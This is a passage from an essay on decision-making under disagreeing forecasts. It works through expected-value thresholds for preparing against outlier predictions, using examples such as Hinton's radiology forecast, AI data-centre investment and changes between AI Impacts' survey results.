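where *p* is the probability of the event. If it costs $1 million to prevent a $20 million loss entirely, preparing makes sense at any probability above 5%. At 6.9%, the geometric mean of the ten forecasts, the expected saving is about $1.4 million. A planner can spend the money and still think there is a 93% chance that the event won't happen.

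The choice of pooling rule can change such a decision. If the preparation would prevent only half the loss, it is worthwhile only when the probability is above 10%. The arithmetic mean is just above that, at 10.5%, and the other rules give figures below it. When a decision is that close, the planner would learn more by examining the dissenter's reasons than by arguing about which average to use.

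Preparing for an outlying forecast can also do harm if the forecast is wrong, and the decision to prepare should take that into account. Hospitals could have prepared for Hinton's forecast with less risk than his advice carried, by training radiologists as before and testing the new software alongside them. Similarly, a company that expects rapid growth in AI can prepare for a sceptical forecast by borrowing to build data centres but keeping its debts small enough to survive if customers arrive several years late.

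Some preparations take too long to put off until the evidence improves. A hospital can buy software in months but needs years to train a specialist. The consensus can also move quickly, as it did between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, so anyone whose preparations take five years may have to start while the forecast that justifies them is still an outlier.
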